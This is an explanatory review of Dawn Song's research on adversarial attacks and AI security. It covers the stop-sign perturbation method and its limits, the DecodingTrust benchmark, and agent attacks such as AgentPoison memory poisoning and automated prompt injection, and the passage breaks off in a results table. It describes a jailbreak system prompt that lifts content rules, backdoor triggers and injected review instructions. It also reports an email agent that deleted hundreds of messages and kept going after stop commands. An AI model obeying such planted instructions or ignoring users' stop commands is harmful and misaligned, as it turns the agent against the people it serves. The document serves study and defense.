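# Dawn Song's Berkeley research on adversarial attacks and AI security

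## Threat models and the altered stop sign

Dawn Song is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-directs its Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence (RDI). The center works on AI and on decentralized technology, meaning systems such as blockchains that no single party runs. Song has received an award for being the most cited scholar in computer security, according to *Dawn Song*, a profile by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which named Song a 2025 fellow. This background in security explains much about how Song and many collaborators have studied AI.

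Most machine-learning research measures how often a model gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. Security researchers assume that an attacker is choosing the inputs to make the model fail, so they start from a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For a self-driving car, the attacker might control the camera feed, or might only have a few minutes to glue printed material onto a road sign. A defense that works well against the second attacker can be useless against the first, so calling a system "robust" means little without specifying the threat model.

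Song also distinguishes AI safety from AI security, terms that people often use interchangeably. According to *Towards Building Safe & Secure Agentic AI* (2025), notes on a lecture Song gave that December, AI safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, while AI security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. In Song's view, such attackers have always followed new technology closely. Putting hostile stickers on a stop sign is an attack on a car's security, and if the car then drives into a junction without braking, that is a failure of safety.

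An altered stop sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, though a person would still read it correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular one, such as "Speed Limit 45". An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals and can calculate which changes to an image will push the output in the desired direction. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the outputs, so he or she usually relies on transfer, building the attack against another, available model and hoping that it also works on the target.

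### Robust Physical Perturbations

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) showed how to alter a real stop sign so that an image classifier labels it a speed limit sign. It appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2018. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Washington led the work, with Kevin Eykholt of Michigan and Ivan Evtimov of Washington as equal first authors. Song is the last of nine authors.

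Earlier attacks mostly changed the pixels of a digital image, often by amounts too small for a person to notice. This is harder to do on a street. A camera may not register tiny changes, printers reproduce colors imperfectly, and the attacker can paint on the sign but not change the trees behind it. The biggest problem is that an approaching car photographs the sign from constantly changing distances and angles, so a pattern that works in one photograph may fail in the next.

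The method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), handles these problems by putting them all into one quantity, which a computer then makes as small as it can:

> λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target )

Here δ is the perturbation, or the change in color at each point, and M is a mask, a grid of ones and zeros. Multiplying by M removes every change outside the permitted area, so the pattern stays on the sign, and an attacker can shape that area to look like ordinary graffiti. The first term penalizes the size of the change, and raising its weight λ gives a subtler pattern.

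The non-printability score (NPS) measures how poorly a printer can reproduce a pattern's colors. Each color in the pattern contributes the product of its distances from all the colors a printer can produce, and the score is the sum of these products. A color that exactly matches a printable one adds zero, because one of its distances is zero. Colors far from anything printable raise the score.

The last term measures how well the pattern fools the classifier. Each xᵢ is a picture of a stop sign. Some are real photographs taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, and others are versions that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted with software. Tᵢ fits the pattern to the sign in that picture, rotating it if the sign is rotated. The function f is the classifier, and J measures how far its output is from the label the attacker wants. Because the computer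 minimizes the average of J over all the pictures, it has to find a single pattern that works from many viewpoints.

The researchers ran the calculation twice to choose where to put the stickers. The first run allowed changes anywhere on the sign but used a size penalty that favors a few concentrated changes, which showed where the classifier was most sensitive. They then placed the mask over those regions and ran the calculation again.

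For the lab test, the researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off center. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the target label for the altered sign and the correct label for a clean sign photographed from the same spot. For the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone camera to a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, drove toward it at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

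| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Lab settings giving the target label | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size poster with subtle changes | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | none reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |

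These percentages depend on what counts as success. The second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, output the target label, "Speed Limit 80", in 12 of the 15 settings, which gives the reported 80%. It output "Keep Right" in one other setting and correctly output "Stop" in the remaining two. The untargeted rate, which counts any wrong label, was therefore 13 of 15, or about 87%, and is arguably the one that matters for a driver at a junction. With so few settings, a single photograph changes the result by almost seven percentage points. Some of the margins were also thin. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the art stickers' target label a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31, and the table still lists this as a full success.

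The threat model assumed a strong attacker with white-box access to both classifiers, which the researchers had built themselves. They left black-box attacks as an open question, arguing that an attacker might reconstruct a car's model by probing it and that anyone designing defenses should study the strongest attacker first. Both classifiers were small. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers, distinguished only 17 kinds of sign, and reached 91% accuracy on its ordinary test images. Small size alone probably doesn't explain their vulnerability, since a sticker made by the same method caused Inception-v3, a much larger standard classifier, to label a microwave oven a phone in 9 of 10 settings.

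A more serious limitation is that the researchers cropped every image by hand so that the sign sat in the position the attack was designed for. When they later cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the art stickers' targeted success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Untargeted success rates were 90% and 100%, respectively, so the stickers still caused errors, but the attacker had less control over which ones.

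### From classifiers to detectors

A classifier takes one image and returns one label. Nobody in a car crops the pictures first, so a detector has to search the whole scene, mark where each object is and label it. The car also has software that tracks objects from frame to frame and decides whether to brake. An attack that works on the classifier may have no effect on the detector or this other software.

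Lu, Sibai and colleagues raised this objection in a 2017 paper titled *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested printed adversarial road signs on standard detectors and found the detectors very hard to fool.

Song and most of the same collaborators answered the next year in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the security workshop WOOT. They attacked YOLO v2, a fast detector then in wide use. They conceded that the conditions simulated by the original method were not enough for detectors, and in early trials their patterns failed once the sign moved to a different place in the image.

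YOLO v2 divides the scene into a grid of 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, each with its own probability of containing a stop sign. To hide the sign from the detector, the attacker has to keep that probability below the detection threshold in all 1,805 boxes, so the researchers had the computer minimize the highest stop-sign probability in any box. They also placed and rotated the sign at random during the calculation, and they penalized abrupt color changes between neighboring points because blocky patterns lost their effect at a distance.

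Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with a full poster and in 63.5% with two rectangular stickers. Indoors, both figures were about 85%. These results refuted the general claim that detectors are immune, but the attack was again white-box, and the recordings began only 30 feet from the sign. Eykholt and colleagues repeated the outdoor test on a second detector, Faster R-CNN, to see whether the attack transferred. The poster fooled it in 40.2% of frames and the stickers in 18.9%. They called it an important open question whether any of this would affect a complete vehicle.

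### Tests on commercial cars

Six years later, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University tested attacks on four commercial car models from leading US brands, all from model year 2023 or 2024. They reported the work in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 security conference NDSS. They rebuilt three published attacks, including RP2, because none of the original teams had released its code. Each attack aimed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The researchers computed each attack against two publicly available detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars' own systems. Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

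The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 cases. The other two, one of which used RP2, succeeded in all three runs, both against the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

Part of the explanation may be that some cars' software stores a detected sign with its location until the car has passed, which Wang and colleagues had not expected to find. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign.

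Because of this storage, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, since a single detection defeats the attack. If hiding works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the chance that it works at all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An attacker who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so an attack that works just 10% of the time at each of ten such moments has about a 65% chance of success.

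Wang and colleagues applied a formula of this kind to their own measurements of RP2 with white-box access. The attack's average per-frame success rate was 56.8%, but its success rate for the whole approach to the sign was 6.6%, because it worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 meters away.

Storage cannot fully explain the results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that twice failed to show the stop sign did have it. The calculation also simplifies by treating the trials as independent. Each of the 30 combinations produced either three successes or none, so the outcome seems to be fixed for a given sticker and car rather than varying by chance from trial to trial.

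The test conditions probably favored the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 meters, against less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the software had far more chances to detect the sign than it would on a road. In *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car began to brake for a stop sign carrying adversarial patches only after detecting it in three frames within a short time, two of them in a row. Without a defense, performance fell quickly as the car's speed increased. The rooftop tests do establish that an attacker with no inside knowledge could not count on the published stickers to hide signs from ordinary cars. They do not show what an attacker with white-box access to a car's own software could do.

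### Road signs since 2025

If one false detection is enough, attackers should do better by making detectors report nonexistent signs than by hiding real ones, and the newest test on production cars supports this. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that detectors classify as road signs. Ningfei Wang, who led the tests on four cars, is a co-author. The team drove two production cars past the pictures ten times in each scenario, and in 97% of runs the dashboard showed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

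A car that shows a false stop sign on its dashboard may not brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for three older designs. In their outdoor tests, one of the older patterns became effective only at about 15 meters, while theirs worked from 30. The car needs time to react, so a single false detection is not enough if it comes too late. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studied pedestrians wearing adversarial patches on their T-shirts. In several trials, the model reported stop signs far more often than pedestrians, but the vehicle did not stop. Attacks that hide objects can also fail to change how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks that made a component miss more than 70% of objects could still leave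 the full driving system unaffected.

Newer driving software also has vulnerabilities that RP2 did not exploit. *CHAI* (2025) found that plain written commands on a sign can mislead driving systems built on vision-language models, in a form of indirect prompt injection.

Stickers designed with RP2 can still fool classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers used RP2 to design two horizontal bars and stuck them on a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. Four classifiers, including two newer transformer models, each labeled photographs taken from four distances, all under five meters. They were right in 6 of 16 cases. After training with a method that draws on a vision-language model, they were right in 12 of 16. The attacker in this test had no access to the classifiers. The researchers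 left testing against an attacker who knows the defended model and adapts to it for later work.

Adaptive attackers have broken many defenses that looked good in tests, so some researchers prefer defenses that come with a proof. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used PatchCleanser, which blanks out parts of an image with one or two square masks at a time. The masks overlap so that at least one completely covers any small patch, wherever the attacker puts it. If the classifier gives the right label for all 666 masked versions of a clean image, no such patch can change the answer.

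On German road signs, this guarantee held for only 4.8% of test images with an ordinary classifier. A mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues trained the classifier on masked signs so that it learned to use whatever remained visible, and the share rose to 60.0%. With the defense running, accuracy on clean images dropped from 96.1% to 93.7%.

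They define their threat model as one square patch, anywhere in the image, covering 2.4% of the pixels. They used only digital patches and left physical stickers for future work. The guarantee doesn't cover the two bars from the "Speed Limit 35" test, because there are two of them and they are much larger than the patch in the threat model.

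## DecodingTrust, a test of GPT models on eight kinds of trustworthiness

A language model accepts almost any text, so an attacker can try to fool it without altering a physical object such as a road sign. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affected the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI published in March 2023. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested commercial cars. The University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign led the work, and all seven lead authors were based there, including Bo Li, who is listed last of the 19 authors. Song is listed just before Li, among the senior authors. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

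The researchers divided trustworthiness into eight properties:

- **Toxicity:** whether the model writes rude, hateful or otherwise offensive text.
- **Stereotype bias:** whether it agrees with statements such as that a certain group should not work in science.
- **Adversarial robustness:** whether it still classifies a text correctly after an attacker has altered the wording.
- **Out-of-distribution robustness:** whether it copes with unfamiliar inputs, such as sentences in the style of Shakespeare or questions about events after its training.
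- **Robustness to adversarial demonstrations:** whether misleading worked examples in the prompt throw it off.
- **Privacy:** whether it reveals personal information from its training data or from the conversation.
- **Machine ethics:** whether it can tell immoral actions from acceptable ones.
- **Fairness:** whether its predictions about people, such as what they earn, differ by sex, race or age.

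### Ordinary and hostile prompts

An attacker might control any of three parts of a model's input. The system prompt sets the model's role and rules, and the company that builds an application normally writes it. The user prompt contains the request. Either can come with demonstrations, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. Wang and colleagues ran many of their tasks with both harmless and hostile versions of these parts and compared the results.

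In the toxicity test, the ordinary system prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. The hostile one was a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model ignore its rules. It added that the model did not need to obey OpenAI's content policy or human morals, and that toxic, rude language was preferred. The researchers also wrote 33 other system prompts, some of which told the model to play an offensive character or to earn points for insults. All of them led the model to produce toxic text, and a plain instruction to add swear words worked best.

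Much of this assumes that the attacker writes the system prompt. A developer who pays for direct access to the model can do this, but someone typing into a finished chatbot usually cannot. The researchers also considered an intruder who hijacks the prompt of someone else's application.

### How the toxicity score works

The model continues each opening 25 times, and an automated classifier called Perspective API scores each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity. The researchers take the highest score for each opening and average these across all openings to get the "expected maximum toxicity". They also report the "toxicity probability", the share of openings where at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

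Suppose a model writes four continuations for each of two openings. The continuations of the first opening have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and those of the second have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The maximums are 0.6 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.45. One of the two openings has a continuation that scores at least 0.5, so the toxicity probability is 50%, even though only one of the eight continuations is toxic.

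Both numbers therefore describe the worst of many attempts, and they rise with the number of attempts. A model that writes something toxic 1% of the time has about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in 25 independent tries. Measuring the worst result makes sense for a security test, since an attacker can keep trying, but neither number measures how often an ordinary user should expect toxic text.

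The researchers used 1,200 harmless openings and 1,200 toxic ones. For comparison, they also tested GPT-3, an older model that wasn't trained to follow instructions.

| Model | System prompt | Toxicity probability, harmless openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Davinci) | None | 31% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
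| GPT-3.5 | Hostile | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Hostile | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI's safety training clearly worked under ordinary conditions, but a hostile prompt of a few sentences undid it. Under that prompt, both models' probabilities of producing toxic text were too close to 100% to distinguish them. GPT-4 did have a higher expected maximum toxicity on harmless openings, at 0.91 compared with 0.76 for GPT-3.5.

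### Privacy and altered text

For the privacy test, Wang and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron, a public collection that they suspected was in the models' training data. They tested the models on about 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses, giving the name and asking for the address. When the prompt included five correct pairs from the same domain (the part of an address after the @ sign), GPT-4 gave the right address for up to 48% of names. GPT-3.5 reached 44% with the prompt wording that worked best. When the examples came from other domains, both models stayed below 1%.

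The researchers took this as evidence that the models had memorized addresses. But the models may have guessed some of the correct addresses, because five examples from one company can be enough to work out its address format. The version of the collection used in the test left out Enron's own addresses, which follow a predictable first-name, last-name pattern, but other companies use similar patterns. Guessing from examples is a less likely explanation for correct answers in a test that gave the models the text preceding an address in the original email. The best results in that test were 5.2% for GPT-3.5 and 4.0% for GPT-4.

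The robustness test measured how well the models classified adversarially altered text. On AdvGLUE, an existing set of such texts, GPT-4 classified 78.2% correctly and GPT-3.5 67.4%. The researchers then built a harder set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking smaller open models and relying on the attacks to transfer to the GPT models. Wang and colleagues reported in the conference version that on the texts built against one of these smaller models, Alpaca-7B, accuracy fell to 55.6% for GPT-4 and 49.2% for GPT-3.5. On one task in this set, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, GPT-4 was right only 23% of the time, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Either the attacks pushed it toward the wrong answer very reliably, or the alterations changed the right answer for some of the question pairs.

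### Why GPT-4 could be easier to mislead

GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard tests, but hostile instructions often affected it more. With an ordinary system prompt, both models almost always declined to agree with stereotypes, each scoring 99 out of 100. When the system prompt told them to be biased against particular groups, GPT-3.5's score fell to 64 and GPT-4's to 40. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including harmful ones.

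The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment on backdoors, hidden rules that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. The researchers planted a trigger in the worked examples. With a harmless task description, the attack succeeded 11% of the time on GPT-4 and 17% on GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 was, if anything, slightly harder to fool. When the task description also contained an instruction to follow the backdoor, the rates rose to 100% on GPT-4 and 35% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 kept its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, so it was doing the real task as well as following the attacker's instruction.

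The explanation doesn't fit every result. GPT-4 protected personal details from earlier in a conversation better than GPT-3.5 did, and misleading patterns in the worked examples affected it less. The researchers also acknowledged that they could not easily explain why the models failed without knowing the training data.

### Eight scores on one scale

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues scored each property from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and added several open models to the comparison. They published the eight scores separately. The last two rows below are simple averages of those scores, added here to show what a single ranking would look like.

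| Property | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7B, chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.0 | 41.0 | 80.0 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.0 | 77.0 | 97.6 |
| Adversarial robustness | 56.7 | 64.0 | 51.0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 73.6 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | 81.3 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | 70.1 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | 86.4 | 76.6 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | 77.6 | 63.7 | 100.0 |
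| Average of all eight | 72.5 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| Average without fairness | 71.7 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, ranks first overall but second if fairness is excluded. Its perfect fairness score is less impressive than it looks, because the score depends on the gap between groups in how often the model makes a favorable prediction. A model that gives everyone the same answer therefore gets 100. Three other small open models, MPT, Falcon and RedPajama, also got 100. The researchers warned that a higher fairness score also indicates weaker predictive ability.

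The score for a single property can average very different results. GPT-4's 41 for toxicity is the average of about 76 under ordinary prompts and 6.5 under hostile ones, so it describes neither situation. A company that controls its own system prompt would care mostly about the first number, while one worried about intruders would care mostly about the second. Llama 2 scored about 80 under both kinds of prompt, so the jailbreak that worked on OpenAI's models had little effect on it.

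The weights are also a matter of choice. The paper gives the three privacy tests weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but the published totals match equal weights. With the stated weights, GPT-4 would have scored 67.2 instead of 66.1. The difference is small, but the data can't determine how many leaked email addresses are as bad as one leaked phone number. The researchers conceded that toxicity, bias, ethics and fairness involve subjective judgments, and left it to later work to check whether their measures agree with people's views.

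### Safety scores and general ability

Another problem is that a safety score may rise simply because models get more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing* for many benchmarks, including some that DecodingTrust uses. Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both papers.

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a general ability score, using the weighted combination of 12 ordinary benchmarks that best captured the differences between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by ability, with 100% for an identical ranking and 0% for no relationship. For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated anything below 40% as low.

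Scores on ETHICS, the main dataset behind the machine ethics score, had a correlation of 82.2% with general ability. The correlation was 65.5% for AdvGLUE, 45.8% for AdvGLUE++, and 61.7% for the unaltered texts behind both, so the attacks had not done much to make these tests measure something separate from general ability. Jailbreak tests had correlations between −28% and −43%, which means that more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks slightly less well. Three tests of bias also had low correlations.

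A property that correlates highly with general ability can still matter. A hospital, for example, would want a model that isn't confused by odd wording. But a developer can improve the score by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues did not test DecodingTrust's combined scores, but their results support testing ordinary and hostile conditions separately, as DecodingTrust does. Under ordinary prompts, GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at recognizing immoral actions (96.1% to 92.7%), which is the kind of gain that comes with general ability. With jailbreaking prompts, GPT-4 failed to recognize 54.5% of immoral actions, compared with 19.9% for GPT-3.5.

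### What a public test can establish

Anyone can download DecodingTrust's prompts, so a developer could train a model on them to improve its score. A model that fails one of these prompts clearly has a weakness. Passing is weaker evidence that a model is trustworthy, because it may reflect such training and because a real attacker would try other prompts.

Wang and colleagues anticipated this. They said their system could generate new prompts automatically, and they planned to keep the new ones private for future tests. Private prompts make it harder to train for the test, but outsiders can't check whether they are fair or the scores are right. The test would also still be fixed, unlike an adaptive attack, in which the attacker responds to each refusal. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argued that fixed benchmarks without adaptive attacks create a false sense of security.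 *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language models, describes DecodingTrust and similar tests as valuable snapshots of a single point in time.

### Versions for images and agents

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a successor for models that read or generate images, with Song and Li again as senior authors. It tests six properties instead of eight: safety, hallucination (making things up), fairness, privacy, robustness to altered inputs and robustness to unfamiliar ones. Newer models were not always safer. When harmful requests were hidden in images, GPT-4o produced harmful content 8.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the older GPT-4V. In a privacy test, GPT-4o identified the city in 60% of recent street photographs and the ZIP code in 27%.

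MMDT also measured separately how often a harmful request gets past a model's filter and how often the output is actually harmful. When the researchers disguised harmful requests as innocent ones, 88% got past the filter of the image generator DALL·E 2, but only 7% of its outputs were harmful. Counting only refusals would have made the model look much more dangerous.

The version for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a command line, came out in May 2026. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An automated attacker searches for ways to make an agent do harm there, and a program checks what happened in the simulation, such as whether money moved. Some agents carried out a harmful action first and refused afterward, so a test based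 only on their replies could have recorded a successful attack as a refusal.

The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. Even the most robust agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had an attack success rate of just over 25%. The highest rate was 59.6%, for the agent OpenClaw running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when the user was the attacker. When a third party planted the instructions, Google's agent framework did worst, at 55.7%. The researchers had already optimized the attacks against a stand-in agent, so these figures are not the odds that a random attack will work. The test is much more realistic than the one in 2023, and it starts from attacks tailored to each goal.

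Chen and colleagues also returned to the idea that following instructions closely creates risk. Several agents were more vulnerable to harmful requests from their own user than to planted instructions, which the researchers attributed to the agents' strong reliance on the user. Agents built on Google's Gemini models were better at resisting harmful requests from the user, perhaps because they were worse at following instructions.

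### Song's commercial interest

Song has had a financial interest in this kind of testing. She co-founded Virtue AI with Li, Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin, and three of the four founders co-wrote DecodingTrust. The company sells automated attacks for finding weaknesses in AI systems, along with guardrails that block harmful outputs and protect agents. According to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025), it had raised $30 million by April 2025, and its customers included several leading AI labs. *Virtue AI*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, dates the company to 2024, the year after DecodingTrust, and lists Song as a founder and board director.

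The agent paper lists Song's affiliations as Virtue AI and Berkeley. It concludes that safety instructions in a prompt are not enough and that agents need further protection, such as external guardrails, which Virtue AI sells. That may well be right, and Li similarly argued in *Guarding the Age of Agents* (2025) that securing the model is only a small part of protecting an agent. But the company stood to gain from the conclusion, so replication by researchers with no stake in it would be especially useful. The team has released the platform as open source, which makes replication easier.

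In June 2026 Meta moved to hire Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the Virtue AI team (Axios, *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026). Days later, Chow described Song as a Meta vice president for AI research (*Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, 2026). By October Meta had parted ways with Virtue AI, and a spokesperson told Gold that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, 2026).

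## Attacks on AI agents and limits on what agents may do

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person can usually read it before acting on it. An AI agent acts on its own output, so the same error can lead it to send an email or delete a file. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier sessions, and an error stored there can affect later tasks.

Song and White, in their slides *Towards Building Safe and Secure Agentic AI*, describe a failure that involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, let an OpenClaw agent manage her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. When the agent reached the limit on how much text its model could take in at once, its software condensed the earlier text and dropped her instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails and kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone, so she had to run to her computer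 to shut it down.

### Flexibility and risk

In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, written for the USENIX Security conference, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers on agent security. Juhee Kim did the work while visiting Berkeley from Seoul National University, and Song is the last author. The team describes an agent by seven design choices. More flexibility in any of them makes the agent more useful but also easier to attack.

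| Design choice | Least flexible | Most flexible | What the flexibility adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data | Any outside data | More places to plant instructions |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Any sensitive data | More damaging leaks |
| Workflow | Simple chat | The model plans its own steps | Attackers can redirect the plan |
| Action | Replies only | Looks things up and changes them | Damage outside the conversation |
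| Memory | None | Kept across sessions | Planted text can come back later |
| Tools | None | Any tool, including other people's | Malicious or altered tools |
| User interface | Text only | Interactive web elements | Leaks through links that load automatically |

These choices matter most in combination. An agent that reads any website, holds private data and can send messages gives an attacker a complete route to the user's files. Without private data, the agent has little to leak, and if it reads only trusted sources, outsiders have few ways to attack it. Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack in which a malicious document in a company email caused an assistant to send private data to the attacker's server without the user clicking on anything.

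Developers can't simply avoid the most flexible settings, because people want that flexibility from an agent. Kim and colleagues recommend least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. They examined six open-source agents for coding and web browsing and found the existing protections patchy. None tracked how untrusted data influenced the agent's later actions.

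### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a shopper might ask an agent to summarize a product's reviews, one of which contains an instruction to open a web page. The agent opens the page, which may be a phishing site. The attacker needed only an ordinary customer account, and the shopper may never see the review.

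An injection turns the agent against its own user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and is trying to get around the developer's rules. An injection also differs from an adversarial image such as the altered stop sign, which works because the model misperceives the sign. Better reading doesn't solve the problem of injections, because a model can read every word of the planted review correctly and still treat a stranger's words as a request from the shopper.

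The underlying weakness is that a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved reviews as one stretch of text. In *LLM agents security duality*, a survey from Wuhan University and the University at Buffalo, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse". A developer can add markers showing where the reviews begin and end, and can train the model to give the user's words priority. Both help, but the model learns only a tendency to respect the markers and can still ignore them.

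Song and White compare this to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a command in the website's database. Programmers fixed that by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never runs the text, but language models have no equivalent fix.

Even a clean separation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. For example, a user might ask it to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. An agent that ignored all instructions in emails would be safe from this kind of attack, but it couldn't carry out the list.

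### Poisoned memory

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) showed in *AgentPoison* that text planted in an agent's memory can stay unused until a request contains a particular phrase. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, and Song and Bo Li are two of its five authors. The attack targets the stored examples that many agents consult before acting. The agent's software converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then retrieves the stored examples with the closest embeddings, which the model uses as a guide.

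The attacker adds a few false examples to those the agent can retrieve and pairs them with a trigger phrase. A computer searches for a phrase that moves any request containing it far from ordinary requests and close to the false examples. The search also favors phrases that read naturally, which filters for strange text are less likely to catch. When a request doesn't contain the trigger, the agent still retrieves genuine examples, so it appears to work normally.

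The researchers tested three agents, adding 20 false examples to about 23,000 in the memory of a driving agent, 4 to the 10,000 passages used by a question-answering agent, and 2 to about 700 for an agent that handles health records. The paper's summary gives the poisoned share as under 0.1%, which is true of the first two agents, but the share was about 0.3% for the third.

The summary also reports an average attack success rate above 80%. This matches the rate for the retrieval step, where the agent retrieved only false examples in 81.2% of tests. The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of tests. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1% on average.

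Even 62.6% may be somewhat high, because some of the failures could be ordinary mistakes. When the agent ran on Llama 3 in one version of the question-answering test, the attack's reported end-to-end success rate was 72.3%. But when the agent had retrieved only false examples, it produced the attacker's target action 22.5% of the time. Without an attack, it answered only 47.5% of questions correctly.

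AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker can add entries to the agent's database and that the trigger will appear in a request. The first assumption is reasonable for a public source such as Wikipedia, but less so for a private memory. The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) doesn't make that assumption. Its attacker has no direct access to the memory system and only plants text in what a tool returns during one session. The agent's own software then saves that text, and later sessions can retrieve it.

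### An automated search for injections

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for injections that work. Zhun Wang of Berkeley led the project, and Song is again the last author. The method adapts fuzzing, which tests software by trying huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes the program fail. The attacker has black-box access and learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

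AgentVigil starts with a collection of known types of injection. It picks a promising one, has a small language model rewrite it, and tests the new version on a range of tasks. A version scores well if it succeeds often, with a bonus for succeeding on tasks where all earlier versions failed. AgentVigil mostly builds on high-scoring versions but sometimes returns to ones it has rarely used, in case they produce better attacks.

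The researchers used two existing benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates a personal assistant that handles email, banking and travel, while VWA-adv tests agents that browse websites.

| Benchmark | Model running the agent | Benchmark's own attacks | AgentVigil's starting collection | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
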